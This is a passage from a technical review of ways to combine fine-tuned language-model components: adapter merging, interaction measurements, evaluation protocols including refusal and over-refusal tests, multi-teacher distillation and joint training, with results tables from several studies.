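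The difference on code prompts also appeared in other models. It was 6.2 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 9.5 at 7 billion and 4.9 on Llama-3.1-8B. Training all the weights of the smallest model, instead of adapters, gave a difference of 4.4 points. The 7-billion-parameter model also showed a two-point difference on mathematics prompts.

The eight predictions made before training the summarisation and translation adapters all held on average, though in the closest comparison the averages were 9.4 and 8.5 percent. The interaction ratio also varied widely with the kind of prompt. For the merge of safety and translation, it was 3.8 percent on mathematics prompts and 38.7 percent on summarisation prompts. A developer therefore has to measure the ratio on the kinds of prompt that users will send.

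### The prompt-format blind spot

The wording around a prompt matters as much as its subject. Zhu and colleagues tested the same merges on 60 code prompts from public benchmarks, each in three formats. With the raw text, the code-and-safety ratio exceeded the code-and-mathematics ratio by 6.9 points. The difference fell to 0.3 points inside the instruction template used to train the adapters, but rose to 12.5 points (95 percent interval 7.7 to 20.9) inside Qwen's chat template, which the adapters had never seen in training. Zhu and colleagues had predicted that the chat template would shrink the difference too.

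In a companion study, Zhu traced the drop in the ratio to its denominator, the average JSD between the merged model's answers and the base model's. The training template activates what both adapters learned, so the merged model's answers move much further from the base model's, and the average JSD rose from 0.025 to 0.32. An interaction of 0.002 would be 8 percent of the lower value but only 0.6 percent of the higher one. The measured interaction did not shrink, and in some cases it was more than twice as large inside the template.

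Two other instruction templates had the same effect. Across all three, the distance from the base model grew by a factor of 11 to 35, and the ratio fell in all 18 comparisons. A prefix of the same length with no instruction didn't consistently raise or lower the ratio.

Few products keep to one format, because system prompts, retrieved documents and tool outputs all change the text around a request. A developer who will only serve the model in its training template could reasonably rely on the small ratio, since what the adapters learned outweighs their interaction in that format. But the template stops keeping the ratio small as the number of components grows. In the same template and at the same coefficient, the ratio was 0.3 percent for two adapters and 82 percent for six.

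Ordinary benchmarks may miss the interaction as well. Zhu and colleagues ran the programs that the merged models wrote and calculated the interaction from the share that passed the tests. On an extended version of HumanEval, the code-and-safety merge's interaction was 4.1 points larger (interval −2.4 to 12.6). On a second benchmark, the difference was −0.1 points (−2.7 to 2.4). These results are compatible with no difference and, on HumanEval, with a substantial one. They also found that the interaction is largest at the first token and shrinks by a factor of 5 to 35 over the next 48 tokens, so finished programs may show little of it.

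### Erasing the interaction from collapsed merges

It would be natural to conclude that a large interaction causes a bad merge, but Zhu's erasure experiments, mentioned in the first section, suggest otherwise. At a chosen layer, the method computes

I = h(merge) − h(A) − h(B) + h(base)

where h is the list of internal activations that the layer receives. It then subtracts I from the merge's activations and lets the remaining layers continue. At that layer, the merge is now in exactly the state that addition predicts.

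When Zhu erased the interaction at layer 3 or 8 of 28 in a working merge of code and safety adapters, later layers rebuilt at least 99 percent of it before the output. Erasing it at layer 25 cut the interaction ratio by 56 percent, but even this didn't make the merged model better at predicting the code specialist's answers.

Zhu then tested merges that had collapsed. In three training runs, merging six adapters at a coefficient of 1.5 reduced the code score from about 0.9, the score of the code component alone, to 0.40, 0.19 and 0.67. Erasing the whole interaction near the output left all three scores exactly the same, but doubling it lowered the score from 0.40 to 0 in one run and from 0.67 to 0.22 in another.

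The result was similar for a 7-billion-parameter model that Zhu broke in another way, by merging three adapters at a coefficient of 2. Erasure recovered at most 4 percent of the lost performance.

One objection is that erasing the interaction once is not enough, because it forms again with every new token. Zhu repeated the six-adapter experiment, erasing the interaction at every token and at up to three late layers. This did not repair the merged models, which scored between 0.25 and 0.39, while the components alone scored about 0.9. One run improved and two got worse.

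Some results don't fully fit this picture. Erasing only a quarter of the interaction at every token raised the code score in all three runs, by 0.01, 0.10 and 0.24, although it made the models worse at predicting the specialist's answers. Erasing all of it once at an early layer recovered about a third of the loss in two runs but made the other run worse. Zhu did not predict or explain either result. The experiments are good evidence that the interaction was not the main cause of these collapses, but they are not good evidence that it is always harmless.

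Lowering the coefficient worked better. On the 7-billion-parameter model, one training run lost 30.2 percent of its code performance at a coefficient of 2, 14.7 percent at 1.5 and 10.5 percent at 1, averaged over four merging rules. This suggests that the components' separate weight changes caused the loss.

### Distance from the specialists' internal states

Zhu also asked whether any measurement could identify the best merging rule. The table shows four rules applied to the same six adapters at a coefficient of 1.5. "Trimming" keeps the largest 20 percent of each adapter's changes and adds them together. The last column gives the average distance between the merged model's internal activations and those of the specialists.

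| Rule | Code score | Interaction ratio | Distance from specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIES | 0.84 | 93% | 26.7 |
| Trimming | 0.73 | 77% | 31.2 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.42 | 64% | 38.1 |
| DARE | 0.18 | 68% | 44.7 |

TIES produced the best model but had the highest interaction ratio, so a developer who chose the model with the lowest ratio would have ended up with one that scored half as much. This is partly because each rule had its own additive prediction, and TIES doesn't simply add weight changes. When Zhu used one shared prediction for all four rules, their ratios differed by at most 1.5 percentage points while their scores differed by 0.6 or more, so the ratio gave almost no indication of which rule was better.

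Distance from the specialists ranked the rules correctly here, and correctly or nearly correctly in each training run. It also matched the order on the most damaged 7-billion-parameter merges, where TIES solved 67 percent of grade-school mathematics problems and 41 percent of HumanEval, while DARE solved 31 and 6 percent. On the larger model, the interaction ratio ranked the rules correctly in seven of nine settings, but in the most damaged setting it was nearly the same for all four rules.

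The result is promising, but the test was small. A measure with no predictive power would rank four rules correctly one time in 24, and only one of the three larger runs met Zhu's definition of collapse. The distance may also mostly reflect how far each rule moved the weights. TIES and trimming discard most of the changes, which helps when the changes are too large. But a merge that changed almost nothing could stay fairly close to its specialists without having any of their skills.

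A developer can check for this by measuring how far the base model is from the same specialist on the same prompts. If the base model is closer than the merged model, merging has moved the model away from how the specialist processes those prompts.

Cao and colleagues, a separate group, had earlier found that merging losses rise with the distance between specialists' hidden states. This is related evidence, but it compares the specialists with each other, not with the merged model. They measured the distance at the last layer on five examples per task, and the result held for four of five merging rules, all except DARE.

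This distance could matter because a merged model cannot be close to two specialists that are far apart. If the specialists' activations are 10 units apart, the merged model's activations must be at least 5 units from those of at least one specialist. But a difference matters only on prompts where it affects the answer. A code specialist and a translation specialist may process poetry very differently without either being wrong, so the developer should measure the distance from each specialist on that specialist's own prompts.

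Cao and colleagues also replaced the most distant task in a group of eight with a closer one, and the worst loss fell from 71 to 18 percent. This result is weaker support than it seems, because they removed the task that had collapsed.

The interaction ratio is still useful for deciding where to look for conflicts. Zhu and colleagues recommend measuring it on raw prompts, keeping all task vectors at the same length, and comparing it with the ratio for a control pair that shares one component. For example, if the ratio is much higher for code and safety than for code and mathematics, the developer should write more tests that involve both code and safety. The ratio is meaningful only for merges that add weight changes. Internal distances are more useful for choosing between merging rules when some of the merges are badly damaged.

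Neither measure is enough to approve a merge. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether their safety merges complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. The two interaction studies share a lead author, use models of at most 8 billion parameters, and rely mainly on rank-16 adapters. Nobody has yet shown that the findings hold for much larger models or for components with far more training.

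### Losses that an average hides

Behavioural tests can also mislead a developer who looks only at the average score. Cao and colleagues merged eight specialists by averaging them, each built on Qwen2.5-7B for one language task. The table gives accuracy in percent and the drop in accuracy relative to the specialist.

| Task | Specialist | Merge | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 96.0 | 94.5 | 1.6 |
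| Whether one text implies another (small dataset) | 89.9 | 88.1 | 2.0 |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical | 86.1 | 82.5 | 4.2 |
| Whether one text implies another (large dataset) | 90.8 | 86.1 | 5.1 |
| Whether a passage answers a question | 95.3 | 88.3 | 7.4 |
| Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 88.0 | 74.0 | 15.9 |
| Whether two questions are duplicates | 88.0 | 63.2 | 28.2 |
| What a pronoun refers to | 78.9 | 19.7 | 75.0 |

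The average loss is 17.4 percent, but almost none of these tasks had a loss close to that. Five lost less than half as much, and the pronoun task lost more than four times as much.

Individual outputs can reveal failures that the scores hide. On detecting duplicate questions, the models produced by all five merging rules scored exactly 63.2 percent. That is about the share of pairs in the dataset that are not duplicates, so the merged models were probably answering "no" every time. If so, they had lost the skill entirely, although the score alone makes it look only weakened.

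Choosing merge weights by the average has the same weakness. *ACLArena* (2026) compares merges of models trained for different abilities, including search, online shopping and following instructions. Equal weights gave the highest average, 31.6, compared with 29.5 when the search model had the largest weight. But the merges that favoured search, shopping or instructions were each better at the ability they favoured, and no set of weights kept every ability strong. A developer who needs good search and can accept weaker shopping would choose the wrong merge by looking at the average.

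### Properties that nobody trained for

A merge can also change properties that none of the components was meant to affect. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) studied this in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* by merging instruction-tuned models back towards their base models to restore calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 90 percent confident in each answer in a set and 60 percent of them are right, its calibration error on that set is 0.30.

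The table shows their results for Google's Gemma-3-12B. The first column is the share of the instruction-tuned model in the merge, from 0 for the base model to 1 for the fully tuned one. The knowledge column shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult multiple-choice questions, and calibration error is measured on the same test. Higher is better for every measure except calibration error.

| Share | Knowledge | Calibration error | Following instructions | Mathematics | ToxiGen safety |
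|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.27 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.35 | 55.5 | 48.5 | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 55.1 | 58.2 |
| 1 | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 86.4 |

At a share of 0.9, the merged model's score on ToxiGen, a test about hateful statements, fell by 28 points. A developer who ran only the other tests would have seen what looked like a clear improvement. The merged model scored slightly higher on knowledge than the instruction-tuned model, was better calibrated, and scored within a point of it on instructions and mathematics.

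The ToxiGen score is harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues describe it as a measure of toxic output, but in the standard version in the evaluation package they used, the model judges whether a statement is hateful. The base model and the three merges closest to it all scored exactly 43.2, as they would if each gave the same answer for every statement. The drop at 0.9 may therefore mean that the model became worse at recognising hateful statements, not that it wrote more of them. Either would be a serious failure in a product that moderates comments.

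Qwen2.5-7B was the only other model in the safety tests. At a share of 0.9, its ToxiGen score fell from 82.8 to 58.1, but its instruction-following score also fell, from 71.4 to 56.8, and its mathematics score from 49.0 to 35.8, so ordinary benchmarks would have revealed the problem. How much these benchmarks reveal evidently depends on the model.

Hu and colleagues argue that a merge between a public base model and its tuned version is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. Their results don't quite support this. All nine Qwen merges scored below the base model on ToxiGen, by one to two and a half points, and most scored slightly higher on a test of hazardous knowledge. These differences are small and may be due to chance. More fundamentally, a company's users would otherwise have had the tuned model, so the merge has to be at least as safe as that model.

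### A test protocol

A developer can combine these checks as follows:

1. Write down the pass marks before building the final merge.
2. Run each component's own test on the base model, the specialist and the merge.
3. Repeat the tests with raw prompts, the training template and the format that the product will use.
4. Add prompts that call on two components at once.
5. Measure refusals of harmless requests as well as harmful ones.
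6. Test properties that no component targets, such as calibration, toxicity and general knowledge.
7. Repeat the comparison with several training seeds when choosing between merging methods.

Comparing the base model's score with the specialist's shows whether a test can detect the specialist's skill. In one of Zhu's code tests, the base model scored 0.96 and the code specialist 0.92. That test could detect a collapse, but a merged model that had lost everything the specialist learned would still have passed. If the specialist doesn't clearly beat the base model, the developer needs a harder test or one closer to the specialist's training.

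Song and Zheng recommend testing skills in combination as well as individually. For code and refusal, this means scoring four groups of requests separately: harmful requests with and without code, and harmless requests with and without code. Suppose a merged model refuses 95 percent of ordinary harmful requests but only 40 percent of harmful coding requests. If one harmful request in ten involves code, the overall refusal rate is 89.5 percent, which makes the failure easy to miss.

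The most informative prompts are close to the boundary between what the model should help with and what it should refuse. For example, it should help a user check their own server for weak passwords but not collect other people's passwords. Someone has to decide the right response to each prompt before seeing the outputs. If the developer's colleagues can't agree on that response, the policy needs more work, and the components may be fine.

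Testing only harmful requests would favour a model that refuses everything. Testing each specialist separately shows where excessive refusals come from. Choudhary and colleagues merged a refusal specialist with one for harm grading. The refusal specialist alone refused 26 percent of harmless prompts, so interference didn't create that problem.

Merges that differ only in their seed can score very differently. Zhu's collapsed merges scored 0.40, 0.19 and 0.67. Three seeds are a minimum, and even then a given method has a one in eight chance of beating an equally good one in all three runs. Results from other seeds don't replace a test of the exact model the developer plans to release.

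The pass marks depend on the product. A coding assistant might have to keep at least 80 percent of each specialist's improvement over the base model, refuse at least 95 percent of harmful coding requests, and refuse no more than 2 percent of harmless ones. The model should meet each mark in every format, not just on average.

A pass is more reliable when the test has more prompts. With 100 harmful prompts and a pass mark of 95 percent, a merge whose true refusal rate is 90 percent will pass about 6 percent of the time, and one whose true rate is exactly 95 percent will fail about 38 percent of the time. If even one failure would be unacceptable, the developer needs many more prompts. Finding no failures in 300 prompts rules out a failure rate above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, but only for prompts like those in the test.

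If the merge fails on prompts that involve two components, the four-way comparison can help identify a remedy. Suppose the base model refuses 30 percent of harmful coding requests, the refusal component alone refuses 90 percent, the code component alone refuses 20 percent, and the merge refuses 45 percent. Adding the two components' changes in log-odds predicts a refusal rate of about 84 percent, so most of the shortfall comes from the interaction. Using smaller coefficients or mixing the components' outputs may help.

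If the code component alone refuses only 1 percent, the prediction falls to about 17 percent. The merged model would then be unsafe even if the components combined without interference. Mixing their outputs with the same weights would reproduce the failure, so the developer has to give the refusal component more weight or retrain the code component with examples of harmful requests it should refuse.

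## Choosing between joint training, merging and distillation

If a merged model fails its tests, the developer can try other coefficients, but a different way of producing a single model may suit the components better. There are four main routes:

- Joint training trains one model on all the tasks or rewards together.
- Merging adds up the weight changes of separately trained specialists.
- Distillation trains one student to imitate each specialist in that specialist's domain.
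- Alternation repeats short rounds of training and merging.

The choice often depends on what data and models are accessible. Joint training needs all the data or reward functions in one place. Merging needs only the specialist models' weights. Distillation needs prompts from every domain and the specialists' outputs, but not their training data. Alternating between training and merging requires every team to restart from the same merged weights after each round, so teams can't work at their own pace.

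### How multi-teacher on-policy distillation works

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) starts with a student, usually a copy of the specialists' base model, and repeats five steps:

1. The developer draws a prompt and assigns it to the specialist for its domain.
2. The student writes a response. If the task involves tools, the student's actions run in a live environment.
3. The specialist processes the student's response and gives, at each position, its own probabilities for the next token.
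4. The training algorithm changes the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the specialist's.
5. The updated student writes the next batch of responses.

At each position, the loss is the KL divergence between the student's distribution π and the specialist's distribution πₖ, summed over every possible next token v:

KL(π ‖ πₖ) = Σ π(v) · ln(π(v)/πₖ(v))

Suppose a harmful request goes to the refusal specialist. The student would begin with "Sure" with probability 0.6 and "Sorry" with probability 0.4, while the specialist's probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence between them is 0.75. If training moves the student to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence falls to 0.04. A reward model gives one score for a whole response, while distillation makes this comparison at every token, or 500 times for a 500-token response.

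"On-policy" means the student trains on its own responses. A student that only imitates the specialists' responses gets no practice with the situations that follow its own mistakes. If it goes wrong at 1 percent of steps, it will make at least one mistake in about 40 percent of 50-step tasks.

Supervised distillation is the alternative that takes less compute. The specialist models generate responses once, and the developer keeps the correct ones and trains the student to reproduce them. The developer can reuse those responses in later training runs.

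According to *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3, Nemotron 3 Ultra, Motif 3 and Solar Open 2 use MOPD, while Step 3.5 Flash and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 use supervised distillation. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that most large MOPD systems compare probabilities only for the token the student wrote, while DeepSeek-V4 compares them across the whole vocabulary. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra uses an earlier checkpoint of the student as an extra teacher in areas that no specialist covers.

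Distillation leaves value conflicts for the developer to settle. For example, a request for malware could go to the code specialist or the refusal specialist, and the student learns from whichever one the developer chooses. The distillation studies in this section assign each training prompt to one specialist by domain, so the student never has to match two specialists on the same prompt.

### The Apple and Duke comparison

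In October 2026, researchers at Apple and Duke University tested whether MOPD is worth the resources it requires. They compared the methods on four models, using two sets of three specialists. The mixed set covered mathematics, instruction following and database queries. The agent set covered database queries, household chores in a text simulation, and online shopping. They trained each specialist by applying reinforcement learning to a copy of the model that later became the student.

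The table gives each method's total improvement over the base model as a percentage of the best specialists' total improvement. The merging column uses the best merge found for each case.

| Model and specialists | Joint training | Merging | Supervised distillation | MOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, mixed | 92.3 | 86.2 | 94.7 | 96.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, agent | 101.9 | 88.3 | 98.3 | 96.8 |
| Ministral 3B, mixed | 93.2 | 99.7 | 95.5 | 97.0 |
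| Ministral 3B, agent | 92.7 | 77.6 | 95.1 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, mixed | 103.5 | 101.8 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, agent | 102.6 | 86.8 | 96.4 | 95.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, mixed | 102.3 | 98.9 | 98.2 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, agent | 100.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.3 |

Joint training averaged 98.6 percent, MOPD 97.4, supervised distillation 97.0 and merging 92.3. Several of the joint results varied by four or five points between training runs, so a score of 102 is hard to tell from 100. On benchmarks outside the specialists' domains, scores fell least with joint training, by an average of 1.1 points, compared with 2.5 for MOPD, 2.7 for merging and 3.6 for supervised distillation.

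The researchers conclude that merging works better on larger models and when the specialists' skills overlap less. Merging recovered 99 percent of the gains on the 8B model and 87 percent on the 1.7B model. It recovered an average of 96.6 percent on the mixed set and 87.9 percent on the agent set. But the pattern is less regular than these averages suggest. The difference between the two sets comes entirely from the 3B and 4B models, and on the mixed set those two models merged slightly better than the 8B model.

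Merging did this well only after a search for good coefficients. On the 8B model's validation data, a plain average of the specialists recovered 54 percent of the gains on the mixed set and 50 percent on the agent set. The merge chosen for the mixed set multiplied the instruction-following task vector by 0.5, the mathematics one by 1.3 and the database one by 0.7. These coefficients add up to 2.5, compared with 1 for a plain average.

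Good merge coefficients can also be close to very bad ones. With the other two coefficients at 0.7, a mathematics coefficient of 1.3 recovered 83 percent of the mathematics gain, but raising it to 1.6 made the model score about 36 points below the base model in mathematics. Finding a good merge took up to 64 attempts, and testing each one took GPU time.

On the 8B model, a full MOPD run took 383 GPU-hours for the mixed set and 416 for the agent set. Supervised distillation took 26 and 18, so MOPD used about 15 and 23 times as much. Generating the student's responses took most of MOPD's time. The supervised figures exclude the 14 and 45 GPU-hours spent generating the specialists' responses. If all of that time is counted toward a single supervised run, MOPD takes about 10 and 7 times as much. The comparison doesn't include GPU-hours for joint training or for training the specialists, so it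 isn't enough to determine which full approach uses the least compute.

The Apple and Duke researchers repeated four comparisons from earlier studies that had clearly favored on-policy distillation over supervised distillation. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method and kept only correct teacher responses for supervised distillation. On-policy distillation's lead shrank from 34.3 points to 2.8 in one comparison, from 6.6 to 2.8 in another, and from about 6 to 0.5 or less in the other two. In three of the four, they tuned the settings on the same benchmarks they reported, which could inflate the scores of both methods. On the 8B model, changing the learning rate alone shifted supervised distillation's validation score by up to 11.3 points.

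A bound on success rates helps explain why supervised distillation can match methods that need more compute. If L is the KL divergence between the specialist's and the student's distributions over complete responses, their success rates differ by at most √(L/2). This holds for the divergence in either direction, including the one that supervised distillation reduces, so a low enough loss on the specialist's responses guarantees a similar success rate. If L is 0.02, the gap is at most 10 percentage points. But a loss of 0.001 per token adds up to 0.5 over 500 tokens, which raises the bound to 50 points, too large to guarantee much.

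When the specialists were larger than the student, supervised distillation lowered the student's scores outside agent tasks much more than MOPD did. With 8B specialists and a 1.7B student, those scores fell by an average of 14.8 points, compared with 3.3 for MOPD. On agent tasks, supervised distillation recovered 99 percent of the gains, while MOPD recovered 73 percent. Merging is impossible here because the models differ in size.

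### Why a tie on 168 tasks doesn't prove equality

*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) compares merging with joint training on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model completes tasks across simulated apps. McClendon trained one Qwen3-8B specialist on the easiest of three difficulty levels, another on the middle level, and a joint model on both, then merged the two specialists with TIES and with RAM+. RAM+ averages the changes at weights that both specialists altered and slightly amplifies the changes that only one made.

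| Model | Tasks completed, out of 168 | Average share of checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11 | not reported |
| Easy-task specialist | 21 | 0.379 |
| Medium-task specialist | 23 | 0.523 |
| TIES merge | 24 | 0.446 |
| RAM+ merge | 26 | 0.459 |
| Joint training | 27 | 0.539 |

The joint model completed 14 tasks that the RAM+ merge failed, and the merge completed 13 that the joint model failed. The difference was not significant in a standard test, but with only 27 such tasks, one model would have had to complete at least 20 of them for the difference to be significant.

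An approximate 95 percent interval for the joint model's lead runs from −5.5 to +6.7 percentage points. The joint model completed 16.1 percent of tasks, so this tie could occur even if merging truly reduced performance by about 40 percent. At the same rate of disagreement, a test would need about 1,400 tasks to detect a true difference of 3 points four times out of five. To show that two methods are equally good, a tester has to set a margin in advance, such as 2 points, and collect enough data for the whole interval to fit inside it.

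Neither the joint model nor either merge completed significantly more tasks than the medium-task specialist alone, so the test also couldn't distinguish a successful merge from no merge at all. McClendon trained each model only once and describes the result as a failure to find a difference, not as proof of equivalence.

A finer score suggests that merging did reduce performance. AppWorld checks each task with several automatic tests, and the joint model and the medium-task specialist both passed a significantly larger share of them than either merge. McClendon warns against reading much into this, partly because the merges completed more whole tasks than the specialist. But they completed only one and three more, which is well within chance, so the two measures don't really conflict. Each model comes from a single training run, which is a better reason for caution.

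McClendon attributes the similar results of the two merging rules to the weak alignment between the task vectors. Their cosine similarity was between 0.06 and 0.10, and their signs agreed at 51.9 percent of the weights that both had changed, about the rate expected by chance. Because there was so little agreement to preserve, both rules behaved much like plain averaging.

The adapters' small size alone does not explain the low cosine. The cosine rose from 0.002 after one round of training to 0.103 after nine, while random adapters of the same shape gave values below 0.0001. Adapters from the same specialist at two points in training had a cosine of about 0.8. A developer can compute the cosine quickly because the inner product of B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ equals that of B₁ᵀB₂ and A₁A₂ᵀ, which are only 16 by 16 for rank-16 adapters.

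These nearly orthogonal specialists were trained on two difficulty levels of the same benchmark, so a low cosine similarity doesn't show that two components have unrelated skills.

### Mixing data or merging models for three values

The evidence so far concerns skills. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared joint training with merging for three values: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They used ten sets of preference pairs and trained with DPO, which learns directly from such pairs. For joint training, they combined the data in three ways, including Hummer, which filters out conflicting examples. For merging, they trained five specialist models, one for each value and two for pairs of values, and tried 13 rules for combining them.

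The paper's own rule, RESM, did best. It extends TSV-Merge, which separates the components' main directions. In each layer, RESM weights a component by the size of its unusually large changes and keeps more directions where most changes are tiny. In the table, the safety test contains harmful requests, and the last column measures how well a model avoids refusing harmless ones. Higher scores are better in every column.

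| Model and method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safety | Avoiding needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, before training | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 |
| Best data mixture | 60.1 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 |
| Plain average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 91.7 | 41.5 |
| RESM merge | 59.6 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 |
| Mistral 7B, before training | 41.7 | 62.2 | 78.1 | 74.7 |
| Best data mixture | 42.5 | 62.1 | 81.9 | 75.3 |
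| Plain average | 42.4 | 60.6 | 81.5 | 72.9 |
| RESM merge | 43.2 | 61.5 | 84.3 | 80.3 |

Yang and colleagues score each method by its average relative improvement in the three values. RESM gained 15.0 percent on Llama-3 and 3.4 percent on Mistral, compared with 10.2 and 1.5 percent for the best data mixture. Two of the averages used to calculate the mixture's Llama-3 gain don't match its individual test scores, and recalculating them lowers the gain to 8.8 percent. With that correction, seven of the 13 merging rules beat the mixture on Llama-3, up from four. Four rules beat it on Mistral, and plain averaging did worse than the mixture on both models.

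On Llama-3, most of RESM's advantage comes from refusing fewer harmless requests, which counts for half of the harmlessness score. On harmful requests, the merged model was slightly less safe than the original, while the model trained on the data mixture was slightly safer. A developer mainly concerned with harmful requests would prefer the mixture, even though its overall score is lower. On Mistral, the merged model was better on both parts of the harmlessness score.

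The Mistral results also show a conflict between values. Training for honesty alone raised honesty from 62.2 to 65.2 but lowered the score for avoiding needless refusals from 74.7 to 60.8. Training for harmlessness alone lowered honesty to 59.0. The RESM merge and the best data mixture both scored slightly below the original model on honesty, but their overall scores rose because the other two values improved.

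This is the most direct evidence on combining values, and it favours a carefully chosen merging rule over these particular data mixtures. It doesn't show that merging resolves conflicts between values. It also doesn't compare merging with reinforcement learning on several rewards, where a developer could use a veto or a gate.

### Specialists far from the base model

The Apple and Duke study used specialists trained only with reinforcement learning, which usually changes the weights little. Liang, Qu and colleagues, most of them at the video company Kuaishou, found that merging did much worse with specialists that had also had large-scale supervised training. They trained six specialists from one 35-billion-parameter model. The table shows three of the six domains, but recovery is calculated over all six.

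| Method | Business understanding | Agentic business tasks | General reasoning | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.9 | 72.9 | 75.3 | 0% |
| Specialist for each domain | 81.3 | 74.6 | 79.2 | 100% |
| Plain average | 80.2 | 71.9 | 74.4 | 24% |
| TIES | 83.1 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 42% |
| Supervised distillation | 80.0 | 70.7 | 74.1 | 11% |
| Plain MOPD | 81.5 | 69.3 | 75.9 | 30% |
| Merging, then distillation | 80.9 | 74.3 | 78.9 | 97% |

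Compared with the model that all the specialists started from, the plain average gained 3.3 points in business understanding but lost about one point each on agentic tasks and reasoning. To find out why, Liang, Qu and colleagues moved the weights gradually from the starting model to each specialist. Most of the gain in business understanding came early on the path, but the gains in reasoning and agentic tasks came only near the end, farther than an average of seven models can go.

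The baselines may have been weak. Liang, Qu and colleagues ran supervised distillation at the learning rate they used for their own method, 0.000001, while the rates that worked best in the Apple and Duke study were 2 to 20 times higher. They also tried only one setting for each merging rule, and on the Apple and Duke models the untuned average often recovered only about half of the gains. Because the specialists gained only 3.6 points on average, a one-point difference in score changes the recovery figure by about 28 percentage points. The results show that merging with standard settings can fail badly on such specialists, but they don't show how well merging or supervised distillation would do if tuned.

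Liang, Qu and colleagues used merging only to give distillation a better start. Their method works as follows:

1. They average the starting model and all six specialists to create the student.
2. They choose prompts that a specialist answers correctly and the starting model doesn't.
3. They distil from every specialist with equal weight, and use a frozen copy of the merged student as an extra teacher to limit drift.
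4. If a domain still lags, they average its specialist into the student again and distil briefly.

Starting the student from the merged model helps because the student and the specialists then agree more often on which tokens are plausible. For general reasoning, averaging raised the overlap between the student's 32 most likely next tokens and the specialist's from 69 to 75 percent. After the first three steps, the student that started from the merged model had recovered 91 percent of the specialists' gains, compared with 71 percent when it started from the original model.

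Giving each specialist equal weight mattered even more. Averaging the loss over all tokens instead reduced recovery to 61 percent, because domains with long responses then counted for more. This weighting could do real harm when training a model's values. If refusals average 50 tokens and code answers average 1,000, the average coding prompt has 20 times the influence of the average refusal prompt.

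Chang and colleagues found merging more useful. They combined five specialists in tasks involving images, built on a 30-billion-parameter model. Before any distillation, an equally weighted merge averaged 67.6 across the five domains, compared with 58.1 for the base model and 65.9 for a model trained with supervision on the pooled data. Fifty updates of MOPD raised the merged model to 69.8 and the base model to only 66.5. The merged model's score was then close to 70.9, the average for the best specialist in each domain.

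The comparison with pooled training is biased towards merging, because all the specialists were trained with reinforcement learning and the pooled model wasn't. Two of the specialists had also started from models trained on several domains. One of them, the document specialist, averaged 68.4 on its own, higher than the merged model, and 69.7 after the same distillation. A developer with one broadly capable specialist can therefore start from that model instead of a merge.

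### Alternating training and merging

Averaging several policies once, as rewarded soups do, can miss the best compromise. In the earlier example with two quadratic rewards, averaging gave y = 0, but the best value of y was −0.6. Repeated short rounds of training and averaging can correct this.

Suppose the developer averages the policies, restarts both from the average, and repeats. If both train to completion in every round, the average is always 0, so repeating doesn't help. If each round ends when the first policy has covered half the distance to its own best value, the averages settle at −0.30. If each round ends after a tenth of the distance, they settle at −0.55, and the reward is only 0.006 below the best possible. With very short rounds, the procedure becomes ordinary joint training.

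MapReduce LoRA, a method from November 2025, applies this idea to several rewards. The developer trains one adapter per reward in parallel, merges the adapters into the shared model, and starts the next round from the merged model. Each reward can keep its own training setup within a round, but adding a reward later means running more rounds for all of them.

In *No Pain, More Gain*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) alternate merging with distillation (MOPD). They start from an equal merge of five specialists, run MOPD, and measure each domain on validation data every 25 updates. If a domain has recovered 60 percent or less of its specialist's gain, they add 0.3 times that specialist's task vector and continue. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, average recovery across the five domains was 86.9 percent, compared with 53.8 percent for an equal merge followed by MOPD and 42.8 percent for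 MOPD alone.

The biggest difference was in tool use. The base model completed 5.3 percent of the tool-use tasks and the specialist completed 66.7 percent. Plain MOPD reached only 7.9 percent, while the alternating method reached 69.3 percent. Kim and colleagues trained the tool-use, medical and law specialists with supervised examples, so this result is further evidence that specialists trained this way are harder to combine.

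Most of the 33-point gain over the equal merge comes from choosing better coefficients. When Kim and colleagues added the same total amount of each task vector at the start and then distilled, recovery was 79.0 percent, so spreading the additions over the run contributed about 8 points. But they found those coefficients through the alternating run, and a separate search would have required many distillation runs. Initial scores are a poor guide because a student can start behind another and still finish ahead after distillation.

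Studies calculate recovery, the share of the specialists' gain that the student achieves, in different ways, so their figures are not directly comparable. Kim and colleagues average the percentages for five domains, which gives 86.9 percent. The Apple and Duke researchers instead divide the student's total gain by the specialists' total gain. Applied to Kim and colleagues' scores, that method gives 95 percent, because the large gain in tool use dominates the total. Neither figure shows that the student recovered only 63 percent of the specialist's gain in the medical domain.

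### A decision table

If several rows of this table apply to a project, merging is usually worth testing first because it takes the least compute, and a failed merge can still serve as the starting point for distillation.

| Situation | Route to try first | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| One team can pool the data and the goals are stable | Joint training | A change to one domain may require retuning the whole run |
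| Owners can share weights but not data | Merging with tuned coefficients | The developer still needs test prompts for every component |
| The specialists differ from the student in size or architecture | Distillation | Supervised distillation can damage other skills, so test those too |
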